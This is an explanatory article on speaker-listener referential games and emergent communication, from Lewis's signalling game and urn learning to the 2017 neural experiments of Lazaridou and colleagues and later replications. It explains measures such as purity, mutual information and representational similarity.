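# Speaker-listener referential games and the emergence of symbolic communication

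## What is a speaker-listener referential game?

A speaker-listener referential game is a cooperative game in which a speaker sees an object and sends a message about it, and a listener uses the message to work out which object the speaker meant. The symbols in the message have no meaning at the start of the game. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest game of this kind in his book *Convention* (1969). Since about 2016, machine-learning researchers have had pairs of neural networks play these games to watch a small language develop. This field is called emergent communication, and much of its literature calls the players sender and receiver.

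Suppose a game uses a world of eight objects, each red or blue, round or square, and large or small. (*From Signals to Structure* (2026) also uses two colours, two shapes and two sizes.) In each round, a computer draws four of the eight objects and marks one, say the small red square, as the target. The other three are the distractors, and all four are the candidates. The speaker sees the candidates and the mark, then sends a message made of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, such as 4 and 1. The listener sees the message and the candidates without the mark, and points to one of the candidates. If it points to the target, both players score 1; otherwise both score 0.

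In the first round, the listener has not yet learned a meaning for "4 1", so it has a one in four chance of being right. If it guesses correctly, the speaker becomes slightly more likely to send "4 1" for a small red square, and the listener becomes slightly more likely to interpret "4 1" that way. Over many rounds, these small shifts can add up to a stable mapping from objects to messages, called the players' emergent language, without anyone telling the players what the symbols should mean.

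### Lewis's signalling game

Lewis's signalling game is a model of how meaning could arise from a kind of convention that needs no agreement, spoken or tacit. He was answering an old objection to the idea that language rests on convention. The word "cow" looks conventional because nothing about cows requires it. But people usually set up conventions by talking, and the first speakers had no language to do that in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes W. V. Quine: "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" Some philosophers concluded that language is not conventional at all.

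In the smallest case there are two states of the world, two signals and two acts. Chance picks the state. The speaker sees the state and sends a signal; the listener sees only the signal and performs an act. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 is right in state 2. Both players get 1 for the right act and 0 for the wrong one. A referential game has the same structure, with objects in place of states and pointing in place of acts.

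A speaker's strategy assigns a signal to each state, and a listener's assigns an act to each signal. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, lists four strategies for each side, which makes sixteen pairs. If state 1 has probability p, the pairs earn these average payoffs:

| Speaker | Listener: A→act 1, B→act 2 | Listener: A→act 2, B→act 1 | Listener: always act 1 | Listener: always act 2 |
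|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 1→A, state 2→B | 1 | 0 | p | 1−p |
| state 1→B, state 2→A | 0 | 1 | p | 1−p |
| always A | p | 1−p | p | 1−p |
| always B | 1−p | p | p | 1−p |

Two pairs earn 1 whatever p is. Lewis called these signalling systems. In one of them A means state 1, and in the other A means state 2. Only the players' habits favour one over the other, and in this sense the meaning is conventional. Two more pairs earn 0 because the speaker and listener follow opposite codes. In the other twelve, the speaker sends the same signal in both states, which is called pooling, or the listener does the same act on both signals, or both. When the states are equally likely, all twelve earn 1/2, which is what the listener would get by guessing.

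Some of these poor strategy pairs are still equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. In a pooling equilibrium, for example, the speaker ignores the state and the listener ignores the signal. Signalling systems are strict equilibria, because a player who changes strategy alone does worse.

### When ignoring the signal pays

If state 1 occurs 90 per cent of the time, a listener that always does act 1 gets an average payoff of 0.9 without any information. Skyrms's *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of *Signals*, shows why it is hard for a population to move away from this behaviour. Suppose half the speakers always send A, half always send B, and the listeners always do act 1. A listener that starts to act on the signals receives A or B at random, so it does the right act half the time and its payoff falls from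 0.9 to 0.5. When the states are equally likely, its payoff stays at 0.5. The few listeners that act on the signals can then benefit from the few speakers that do distinguish the states, and signalling spreads.

When two states are equally likely, evolution carries almost every starting population to a signalling system. When they are unequally likely, it sometimes ends in pooling, and does so more often as the gap widens. A little random mutation makes pooling less likely. Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger calculated that, when speakers and listeners mutate at the same small rate, pooling stays stable only if the probability of the more common state is above a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. The stakes also matter, because a listener that ignores the alarm for a rare predator suffers a large loss. How often a designer shows each object can therefore determine whether any language appears,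 even before anyone has chosen a learning method.

With three states, perfect signalling may not evolve even when the states are equally likely. In a pattern called partial pooling, a speaker uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The listener is then right two thirds of the time, and a mixed population of such players resists invasion by better signallers. In simulations by Kevin Zollman, 4.7 per cent of runs got stuck in partial pooling. Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty", but he retracts this at the end of the chapter.

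### From urns to neural networks

Lewis's players were rational, and each knew what the other knew. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how Skyrms replaced their reasoning with natural selection or very simple learning. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) explains the learning model with urns. The speaker has one urn for each state, holding balls labelled with signals, and the listener has one urn for each signal, holding balls labelled with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. A player acts by drawing a ball from the relevant urn and putting it back. After a success, both players add another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn, and neither needs to know that it is in a game with anyone.

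Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that even this is enough for two equally likely states, since the urns eventually settle on a signalling system. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved a weaker result for larger games in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*. Expected payoff tends to rise and converges, but the code may keep synonyms or signals that stand for several states at once. One such code in their paper earns 80 per cent of the best possible payoff.

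Computer scientists had meanwhile been building agents that played such games in more realistic settings. From the mid-1990s, Luc Steels and colleagues ran language games, some of them with robots, in which agents came to share a vocabulary by interacting. Later models of the "naming game", which *Lexical Consensus* (2026) reviews, showed whole populations converging on common words with no central control. The game in which a speaker names one object in a shared scene and a listener points to it goes back at least to Steels and Frédéric Kaplan in 1999, and *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) still uses it. The way the agents learn has changed since then. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, note that the older methods tended to build in strong assumptions,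 which narrowed the range of languages that could emerge.

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The speaker's network takes in a list of numbers describing the target and outputs a probability for each symbol in the vocabulary. It picks a symbol at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the step for longer messages. A player's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to the probabilities of its actions. The listener's policy takes in the message and the candidates, scores how well each candidate fits the message, and turns the scores into probabilities of pointing to each one. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to increase their shared reward. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) advises designers to reward only success at the task, since a bonus for, say, orderly messages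 would build into the language the property the experimenter hoped to find.

Each urn belongs to a single state, so a success in state 1 doesn't affect what the speaker sends in state 2. A network instead uses the same weights for every object, so a success with the small red square also shifts what the speaker sends for the large red square, and the speaker will produce some message even for an object it has never seen.

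Researchers have several reasons to start such networks with no language, even though it is easy to train them on human text. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), whose networks played the game with photographs in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, argued that text teaches statistical associations between words but not how people use words to coordinate with others and get things done. Rita and colleagues use simulation to study language evolution because no record survives of the communication systems between those of early hominids and modern language. Starting without language also gives experimenters more control. If the players already know English, an English-like feature in their code may come from the English and not from the game. Players with no language can still be influenced by human categories, though. Lazaridou and colleagues first processed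 the images with a separate network trained to classify photographs, so the players' input already reflected the categories people use.

### The designer's choices

Lewis's game leaves many design choices open when the states are objects. In *ReferentialGym*, a software framework for these games, Denamganaï and Walker (2020) sorted the published variants by these choices.

One design choice is whether the speaker sees the distractors. The speaker saw them in the round with the small red square, so a symbol for "red" would have been enough if no other candidate was red. A speaker that sees only the target cannot determine which feature will distinguish it from the distractors, so it has reason to describe all of the target's features. Lazaridou and colleagues showed both images to both players, whereas Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov, in 2017, showed their speaker only the target.

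A listener that guesses at random picks the right object half the time with two candidates, and one time in 128 with the 127 distractors that Havrylov and Titov used. Some later games have had 1,000 distractors. More candidates generally require a more precise message, though the precision needed also depends heavily on how alike the objects are.

Vocabulary size and message length determine how many different messages the speaker can send. With V symbols and messages of exactly L symbols, there are V^L possible messages. Ten symbols sent one at a time give ten messages, which is enough to give each of the eight objects its own name. Two symbols in messages of length three give exactly eight, so the speaker must use every message to tell all the objects apart. Lazaridou and colleagues allowed a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. Havrylov and Titov allowed up to 14 symbols in a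 row, and sequences soon became standard. Rita and colleagues expect a tight limit to force compression and so produce a more structured code.

Games also differ in the listener's task. In a discrimination game, the listener picks the target from a set of candidates that also includes distractors. Most people mean this version when they say "referential game", and *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses it with two small networks, in about the simplest system in the field. In a reconstruction game, the listener has no candidates and must reproduce the target, or a list of its features, from the message alone. Denamganaï and Walker observe that reconstruction amounts to discrimination among all possible objects, so the two games are more alike than they look. A vague message can be enough for discrimination when the distractors are very different from the target,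 but it is not enough for reconstruction.

The last choice is whether the players see the same image. If both receive the same photograph, the speaker can succeed by reporting the brightness of one corner. If the listener gets a photograph of the same object from a different angle, this no longer works, and the players have to communicate about a property of the object itself. Denamganaï and Walker considered this variant much harder, and in 2020 they knew of only one study that had tried it.

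### Measuring what the players invented

The obvious measure is communicative success, the share of games in which the listener finds the target. Researchers also want other measures, because in the lopsided Lewis game a listener can be right 90 per cent of the time even when the signals carry no information.

Mutual information measures how much the message reveals about the object, in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. For each combination of state s and message m, one compares the probability of s after hearing m with its probability beforehand, and averages the logarithm of the ratio over all combinations:

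I(S;M) = Σ P(s,m) · log₂ [ P(s|m) / P(s) ]

In the two-state game with equal odds, the mutual information between states and messages is one bit under either signalling system, because each signal raises the probability of its state from 1/2 to 1, and log₂ 2 = 1. It is zero if the speaker pools. When one state has probability 0.9, even a perfect signalling system conveys only about 0.47 bits per round, because there is less uncertainty to remove. The pair that earned 0 in the table, whose speaker and listener use opposite codes, still scores a full bit in the game with equal odds, because the speaker's signal fully identifies the state even though the listener always misinterprets it. Mutual information between states and messages therefore measures what the speaker encodes, and the success rate is still needed to tell whether the listener interpreted it correctly.

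Neither number says anything about how a language is organised. For that the usual measure is topographic similarity, which Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby proposed in 2006 and which asks whether similar objects get similar messages. Take four objects, two symbols, and two languages:

| Object | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | aa | aa |
| red square | ab | bb |
| blue circle | ba | ab |
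| blue square | bb | ba |

Both languages give every object its own message, so both allow perfect success and carry two bits. Topographic similarity is the correlation, across the six pairs of objects, between the number of features in which the objects differ and the number of positions in which their messages differ. Researchers usually convert these distances to ranks first, which changes nothing here. In language 1 the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so the two counts agree for every pair and the correlation is 1. In language 2 the red circle and red square differ in one feature but their messages differ in both positions, while the red circle and blue square differ in both features but their messages differ in one position. The correlation is −0.5. There are 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four objects. Eight of them give a correlation of 1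 and the other sixteen give −0.5, so the average for a randomly chosen code is zero.

The measure only works for messages with several parts. If each object has its own single symbol, any two messages are equally far apart, so the distances between messages don't vary and can't be correlated with anything. Rita and colleagues point out that the measure also assumes that the units of a message carry meaning. In human languages the smallest units are sounds, which mean nothing alone. "Cat" and "cap" differ by one sound, but their meanings are unrelated.

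## How did the first neural version work?

Lazaridou and colleagues presented their game at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2017. They wanted to know whether two networks with no language could learn to coordinate over real photographs, and whether their symbols would have meanings a person would recognise. The networks learned to coordinate in every configuration tested. It was harder to establish what the symbols meant, and the answer depends on the design of the speaker's network and on how one measures meaning.

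### The photographs and the rounds

The objects came from a list of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, in 20 broader categories, such as mammal, weapon and vehicle. *Semantic Feature Production Norms* (2005) describes the full set of 541 living and nonliving concepts, which psychologists compiled for research on how people think about things. About 725 people supplied features for them. For each of the 463 concepts, Lazaridou and colleagues drew 100 photographs at random from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, 46,300 in all.

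A pretrained vision network called VGG processed the photographs for the players. In some runs the players got its final output, 1,000 numbers indicating how likely the picture was to belong to each of 1,000 classes. In others they got the 4,096 numbers from the layer just below, which describe the picture less directly.

In each round, the computer picked two concepts at random, chose one photograph of each, and made one of the two photographs the target. Both players saw both photographs, and the speaker could send only one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. Each player got the photographs in its own random order, so the two could not succeed by using symbols to mean "left" and "right".

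Training ran for 50,000 iterations of 32 rounds each, or 1.6 million rounds. After each iteration, a learning rule called REINFORCE made the choices that had led to a reward more likely. The two networks shared no weights. Lazaridou and colleagues then tested them on 10,000 new rounds, drawn in the same way. The photographs can form about a billion pairs, so almost every test pair was new, although most of the individual photographs had appeared many times in training.

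### The agnostic and the informed speaker

The listener had the same design throughout. It multiplied the vision network's numbers for each photograph by a table of adjustable weights to produce a list of 50 numbers, called an embedding. It also turned the symbol into a list of 50 numbers. It then scored each of the two candidate photographs by computing the dot product of the photograph's list and the symbol's list, which means multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding up the results.

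Lazaridou and colleagues built two kinds of speaker, which they called agnostic and informed. Both turn each photograph into an embedding of 50 numbers, as the listener does, and give a score to every symbol in the vocabulary. They differ in how they compute the scores from the embeddings.

The agnostic speaker squashes each number in the two embeddings to between 0 and 1, joins the embeddings end to end, and computes each symbol's score as a weighted sum of all 100 numbers. The design doesn't link the third number in the target's embedding to the third number in the distractor's, although both measure the same property. If that link is useful, the network has to learn it from the rewards, separately for each of the 50 positions.

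The informed speaker processes the two embeddings together, one place at a time. At each of the 50 places, it passes the target's number and the distractor's number through the same 20 filters. Each filter multiplies the target's number by one weight and the distractor's by another, then adds the results. With weights of 1 and −1, for example, a filter calculates how much more of some property the target has than the distractor. Another filter then merges the 20 results, and the network computes the symbol scores from the merged numbers. The agnostic network could in principle learn the same computation, but the informed network starts out organised to compare the two photographs property by property.

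Informed speakers reached high success sooner, and the two designs produced very different languages. In the table, "class scores" means the vision network's 1,000 final outputs, and "inner layer" means the 4,096 values below them. The last two columns are about purity, a measure of meaning.

| Speaker | Image input | Vocabulary | Symbols used | Success (%) | Purity (%) | Purity minus chance, as printed (points) |
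|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | class scores | 100 | 58 | 100 | 46 | 27 |
| Informed | inner layer | 100 | 38 | 100 | 41 | 23 |
| Informed | class scores | 10 | 10 | 100 | 35 | 18 |
| Informed | inner layer | 10 | 10 | 100 | 32 | 17 |
| Agnostic | class scores | 100 | 2 | 99 | 21 | 15 |
| Agnostic | inner layer | 10 | 2 | 99 | 21 | 15 |
| Agnostic | class scores | 10 | 2 | 99 | 20 | 15 |
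| Agnostic | inner layer | 100 | 2 | 99 | 19 | 15 |

The agnostic speakers identified the target photograph to the listener 99 per cent of the time with two symbols, even when they had 100 to choose from. The informed speakers used up to 58. Some of those could have been synonyms, so Lazaridou and colleagues tabulated which symbols the speaker used for which image pairs and counted the independent patterns in the table. A code with two real signals and many synonyms would have produced one or two patterns, but the informed speaker's code produced about 50.

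### Why two symbols are enough

The listener has to choose between two photographs, which takes one bit of information, and two symbols can carry one bit. But two symbols are enough only because the speaker can see the distractor.

Suppose the third number in each photograph's embedding happens to track brightness. The speaker sends A when the target is the brighter of the two photographs and B when it is the darker. The listener's embedding of A has a large positive third number, and its embedding of B has a large negative one. The brighter photograph therefore has the higher dot product with A, and the darker one has the higher dot product with B. The players will succeed on any two photographs that differ in brightness. The symbols mean "brighter" and "darker", not "bright" or "cat", so the same photograph of a cat gets A next to a coal cellar and B next to a snowfield.

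A speaker that saw only the target could not do this. With two symbols, it could only split the 463 concepts into two groups, and the listener would have to guess whenever both candidates came from the same group. Even with equal groups, this would happen in about half of all rounds, which caps success at about 75 per cent. The same calculation gives a cap of about 95 per cent for 10 symbols and a little over 99 per cent for 58. The informed speakers with 10 symbols scored 100 per cent, so they too must have been choosing symbols partly by looking at the distractor, and their symbols can't have been fixed names for things.

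Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni had already found this problem in a pilot study, reported in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016). They restricted the vocabulary to two symbols as a sanity check, and the agents still came close to solving the game. The speaker's weights showed that it was "cheating" with a rule such as "send symbol 1 if the target has the larger value in dimension 3".

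They also devised a test for it, which they called referential inconsistency. If a speaker uses "red" to pick out object X beside object Y, it should not use "red" to pick out object Z beside X, because X is red too. The test counts how often the speaker sends the same symbol when an image is the target and when it is the distractor. With two symbols, every symbol failed on all three of the pilot's sets of images. With 100 symbols, at most 5 per cent of them failed. A code that fails may still be meaningful, since people also use relative words. For example, "the smiling one" can mean the Mona Lisa beside a frowning face, or a broadly grinning face beside the Mona Lisa.

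Główka, Zubek and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints*, later studied the effect directly. They rewarded agents for keeping the vocabulary small as well as for success, and the speaker that could see the candidates developed symbols that were ambiguous out of context but still gave near-perfect accuracy. Their listener, modelled on the one from 2017, scored each candidate separately and couldn't use the context to interpret an ambiguous symbol. It didn't need to, because the speaker could choose a symbol that fit only one of the candidates. The agnostic speakers of 2017 arrived at their two symbols without any reward for a small vocabulary.

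### Purity

To find out what the symbols meant, Lazaridou and colleagues labeled each of the 463 concepts with the symbol the speaker sent most often when that concept was the target. This grouped the concepts into clusters, one for each symbol. If the symbols had general meanings, guns and bayonets should fall in one cluster and cows in another.

Purity measures how well such clusters match a set of known categories. As Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* explains, one labels each cluster with its most common category, counts the items that belong to the category on their cluster's label, and divides by the total number of items N:

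purity = (1/N) · Σₖ maxⱼ |ωₖ ∩ cⱼ|

Here ωₖ is the set of items in cluster k and cⱼ is the set of items in category j. If 17 items fall into three clusters, and the most common category within each cluster has 5, 4 and 3 items there, purity is (5 + 4 + 3)/17, or about 0.71.

Purity rises with the number of clusters, whether or not the clusters mean anything, and reaches 1 when every item has its own cluster. A code with 58 symbols will therefore look purer than a code with two, whose purity is limited because two clusters can match at most two of the 20 categories. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled which symbols were paired with which concepts, keeping each symbol's frequency the same, and compared the real purity with that of the shuffled codes.

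The informed speaker with 58 symbols had the highest purity, 46 per cent, which was 27 points above chance according to the paper's table. The agnostic speakers had about 20 per cent, listed as 15 points above chance. All eight purity values were significantly higher than those of shuffled codes. From inspection, the authors thought the two-symbol codes divided the world roughly into living and non-living things.

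The last column of this table is labelled as purity minus chance, but it probably shows the chance score itself. If the label were right, a shuffled two-symbol code would score only 4 to 6 per cent. That is too low, because a two-cluster code must score at least the share of the largest category, which with 20 categories is at least 5 per cent and in practice more. A later table in the same paper, for the same concepts, implies a score of 16 per cent. If the column is the chance score, chance is 15 per cent for 2 symbols, 17 or 18 for 10, 23 for 38 and 27 for 58, rising with the number of symbols as it should. The best code would then be 19 points above chance, and the two-symbol codes only 4 to 6 points above it.

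Even a sound purity score can't be used to distinguish a name from a comparison, because it counts only the symbol that each concept gets most often. Suppose A means "more of property 3" and animals tend to have more of property 3 than tools do. Most animals will then usually get A, and the code will look as if it distinguished living from non-living things. In the slides for their conference talk, Lazaridou and colleagues said the agnostic speaker and its listener had settled on a "low level" language.

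They also drew a map in which concepts with similar photographs lie close together, and coloured each concept by its usual symbol. Neighbours often had the same colour, though with many exceptions.

### Different photographs of the same thing

Lazaridou and colleagues designed a second game to discourage codes that compare brightness. They got the idea from game theory, where a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student privately knows that the teacher will be late but may think that nobody else knows. When one of them announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

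Coordination often depends on common knowledge. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes two players who must coordinate when only one of them has learned which game they are in. Even a long but finite chain of "I know that you know that I know" is very different from common knowledge. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that players cannot coordinate on facts that are not common knowledge, so a designer who wants to keep a property out of the language should remove it from what the players share.

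In the new game, the speaker and listener saw different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target was a dog, the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier. A code that depended on a photograph's lighting therefore no longer reliably earned the networks a reward.

The table compares the two games for speakers that received the vision network's inner layer. The "corrected" column is purity minus the last column of the earlier table, used here as the chance score.

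| Speaker and vocabulary | Success (%), same → different photographs | Purity (%) | Points above chance, as printed | Points above chance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 | 100 → 100 | 41 → 45 | 23 → 21 | 18 → 21 |
| Informed, 10 | 100 → 100 | 32 → 37 | 17 → 19 | 15 → 19 |
| Agnostic, 100 | 99 → 92 | 19 → 23 | 15 → 7 | 4 → 7 |
| Agnostic, 10 | 99 → 98 | 21 → 28 | 15 → 12 | 6 → 12 |

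Purity rose by 4 to 7 points. With the figures as printed, the margin over chance fell in three of the four cases, which would mean that the new game mostly failed to make the symbols more meaningful. With the correction, the margin rose in all four cases, by 3 to 6 points. The authors' slide on the result read "It kinda, sorta, works!", and they too described the increase as small.

The increase was small for two reasons. The agnostic speakers kept using two or three symbols, so seeing different photographs did not stop them from making comparisons. Different photographs of one concept are also alike in ways that have little to do with the concept. Pictures of ships tend to be blue, for instance, so a rule about blueness would work for both the speaker's ship and the listener's.

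The new game was also harder than the 100 per cent scores suggest. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both games with the informed speaker and ran each from 100 random starting points. They counted a run as successful if the listener was right at least 80 per cent of the time. When both players saw the same photographs, 96 of the 100 runs succeeded, but only 19 did when the players saw different ones, and the best of those scored 83 per cent on photographs not used in training. They also found that players trained on either game could communicate about random noise, which is strong evidence against the idea that the symbols stood for concepts.

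### Teaching the speaker some English words

Neither version of the game gave people a way to understand the symbols. To provide one, Lazaridou and colleagues borrowed an idea from AlphaGo, the Go program that learned both from records of human games and from playing against itself. Their speaker switched at random, with equal probability, between playing the referential game and learning to label ImageNet photographs with the correct one of 100 object names. Both tasks used the same embedding of the photographs, and each of the 100 symbols in the vocabulary corresponded to one of the names. The researchers hoped that the speaker would use the symbols with the same meanings in the game.

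It largely did. The players still reached full success, after about 5,000 iterations of the game itself. The speaker used 88 symbols, more than in any earlier run, and purity rose to 70 per cent, 37 points above chance. The target was one of the 100 named objects in 632 test pairs, and the speaker sent the symbol for the right name in 47 per cent of these, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance.

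The next experiment used pictures for which the speaker had mostly learned no name. The speaker went on learning labels from ImageNet, but the game now used regions cut from the photographs of the ReferItGame, an earlier project in which people described marked parts of a picture. The players again reached perfect success, and this time used all 100 symbols. For each symbol, up to three pairs were picked in which the listener had chosen correctly, 298 pairs in all. People in the ReferItGame had used any of the 100 names in their descriptions for only 25 of these pairs. In the rest, the speaker's word could at best be a hint to what was in the picture.

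People recruited online took the listener's place, with each symbol replaced by its English name. They saw the two pictures and the word, and chose the picture that seemed more closely related to it. Each pair got ten answers. People chose the right picture 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the difference was statistically significant in a test that allowed for differences among people and among words.

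The successes often involved associations that people also make. The speaker sent "dolphin" for a picture of the sea, and all ten people chose the sea. It sent "fence" for a patch of land, and eight of ten chose the land. Lazaridou and colleagues compared this to metonymy, where a word for one thing stands for something connected with it, as "the crown" does for the monarchy. They took this as a sign that a small and imperfect shared vocabulary might be enough for basic communication between people and machines.

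The trained listener had been right on every pair behind the 68 per cent figure, because Lazaridou and colleagues selected only such pairs. It must therefore have got information from the symbols that people did not get from their English names. It is also unclear how much the game contributed to people's success, because the researchers did not test people with words from a network that had only learned to label photographs. Such a network might well label a stretch of sea "dolphin", since photographs of dolphins mostly show water.

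### What the authors claimed and left open

Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that fairly simple networks can learn to coordinate over a large number of real pictures, and their results support this well, at least for the game in which both players see the same photographs. They also wrote that their results "suggest" that the symbols capture general conceptual properties of the objects rather than low-level visual ones. The evidence for this was weaker, and Baroni later helped to undermine it with the replication. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) called the experiment's evidence for words like "dog" or "animal" mixed. They noted that players might need as few as two symbols if they compared average pixel intensity in patches of the two images.

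The larger question was how to design an environment in which agents develop a language they can use in new situations and with new partners, especially people. The talk on this work ended by warning that neural networks will solve the problem they are given, "but perhaps the 'wrong' way", so a designer who wants human-like meanings has to build a game that requires them. The experiments mostly did not do this. Each speaker played with the same listener throughout, and the label training, which did the most to make the code readable, brought in human words instead of changing the game.

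The paper listed some ways to extend the game: more images, strings of symbols, conversations with several turns, people as occasional players, and agents that swap roles. Later work soon took up several of these. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, also dropped the ready-made vision network and trained agents on raw pixels. Researchers were still studying role-swapping in late 2026, when *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* used agents that speak and listen with all the same weights.

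## Do the symbols stand for concepts?

Before a player in the 2017 games sends or interprets a symbol, it turns each photograph into an embedding. A player that has the concept "dog" should give similar embeddings to two photographs of dogs, even if no single symbol means "dog". Bouchacourt and Baroni looked for such concepts in their trained players' embeddings, whereas most earlier studies had analysed only how the speaker used its symbols.

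### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two networks by the similarities between their embeddings of the same images. The embeddings themselves can't be compared number by number, because the third number in the speaker's list has no connection with the third in the listener's, and the vision network's list has a different length. For each network, one calculates how similar the embeddings are for every pair of images in a set. The score is the correlation between the two networks' sets of similarities, after converting both to ranks. It is 1 if both networks order the pairs from least to most alike in the same way, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

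Suppose three networks assign these similarities to photographs of a dog, a wolf and a car:

| Pair | Vision network | Speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| dog and car | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| wolf and car | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The speaker and the listener rank the pairs of images by similarity in the same order, so their score with each other is 1. The vision network that supplied their input ranks the dog and the wolf as the most similar pair, but both players rank them as the least similar, and each player's score with the network is −0.5.

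Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the real players to agree with each other and with the input. The upper layers of a network like VGG are known to reflect what kind of object a picture shows, and the two photographs in a round always showed different concepts, so keeping VGG's similarities seemed easiest. On 4,610 photographs not used in training, the speaker and listener of the same-image game scored 0.98 with each other, averaged over the 96 successful runs, but each scored only 0.33 with the input.

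In the four runs that failed, the players stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener) and agreed less with each other (0.39). Bouchacourt and Baroni inferred that the players have to drift from the input to communicate. Four failures are weak evidence for that, and the results of the game with different photographs don't support it. In its 19 successful runs, the players scored 0.90 with each other, and 0.40 and 0.37 with the input. In its 81 failed runs, they scored about as low with the input (0.36 and 0.34), so in that game the players drifted whether or not they learned to communicate.

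In the same-image game, photographs of the same concept became less alike. Their average similarity, measured in standard deviations above that of a typical pair, fell from 1.94 in the input to 0.57 in the speaker's embeddings. The similarity of two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for the low score with the input. The players never had to tell one dog from another, so they might have come to treat all dogs as the same. That would change the similarities without destroying the concept, but it should also make photographs of one concept more alike.

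The game with different photographs did less damage. Similarity within a concept fell to 1.07, and similarity within broad categories such as mammals rose a little, from 0.61 to 0.75. This rise is the only sign in the replication that the second game changed the players as its designers intended.

### The noise test

Bouchacourt and Baroni tested whether the players needed objects at all by replacing VGG's description of each photograph with a list of random numbers. The table gives the percentage of rounds the players won in the best run of each game. Players who guessed would win 50 per cent.

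| Game used in training | Test: same photographs | Test: different photographs | Test: noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

The players trained on different photographs did better on noise than on the game they had practised.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also gave the speaker 1,000 pairs of noise vectors twice, with a different member of the pair as the target each time. In both versions of the game, the speaker's most likely symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of the pairs. They concluded that the speaker compares the two inputs instead of describing the target. The figure doesn't establish this on its own. If the speaker sent the same symbol for either target, the listener would tend to choose the same vector both times and be wrong once. A successful speaker must therefore change symbols in most pairs, whether its symbols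 describe the target or compare the inputs. The results with small vocabularies are better evidence. They saw the same patterns with vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols, but a speaker that used two symbols to describe only the target would change symbols in at most half of random pairs.

Agents' success on noise is also limited evidence that their symbols don't stand for concepts. A person could successfully identify one of two inkblots as "the one more like a dog", even though neither shows a dog. Similarly, a code based on concepts could work on noise if random numbers happen to resemble one concept more than another.

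Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found that players can communicate about noise even when their representations do not drift from the input. Their game used everyday photographs from the COCO collection and a newer vision network, DINOv2. The speaker saw only the target, so it could not compare the candidates, but the players' representations still drifted from the input as before, and the players could communicate about noise. The researchers then added a training penalty that grew as the similarities of the speaker, the listener and the input diverged. The penalty stopped the drift and left communicative success unchanged, but the players still did better than chance on noise.

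The penalty also didn't help on a harder test, where players had to tell apart pairs of pictures such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Topographic similarity had gone up, which should mean that the messages had more structure, but the players did no better. Even players whose embeddings match the input well may not put the relevant facts into their messages.

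### Why discrimination doesn't require concepts

When a language has fewer messages than there are objects, some objects must share a message. In a human language such objects usually have something in common. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, turned this into a definition. A language is semantically consistent if two random objects that share a message are, on average, closer together than two random objects in general. Written with variances, where X is the object and m the message, the condition is:

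E[ Var(X | m) ] < Var(X)

The left side is the average spread of the objects that share a message, and the right side is the spread of all the objects.

A speaker has two messages for four equally likely objects at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. One language could group 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, and another could group 0 with 11 and 1 with 10. In a discrimination game with two candidates, the distractor is a random draw from the same four objects, so in both languages it shares the target's message half the time. The listener has to guess in those cases, so the overall success rate is 75 per cent for both languages. If the distractor must differ from the target, the rate is 83 per cent for both.

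In a reconstruction game, the listener must name a position, and its loss is the squared distance from the target. The best answer to a message is the average of the objects that share it. With the first language, the listener answers 0.5 or 10.5 and is always off by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25. With the second language, it answers 5.5 to both messages. It is off by 5.5 for objects 0 and 11 and by 4.5 for objects 1 and 10, so its average squared error is (30.25 + 20.25)/2 = 25.25, the same as for a listener that receives no message.

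| Language | Discrimination success (%) | Average squared error in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {10, 11} | 75 | 0.25 |
| {0, 10} and {1, 11} | 75 | 25 |
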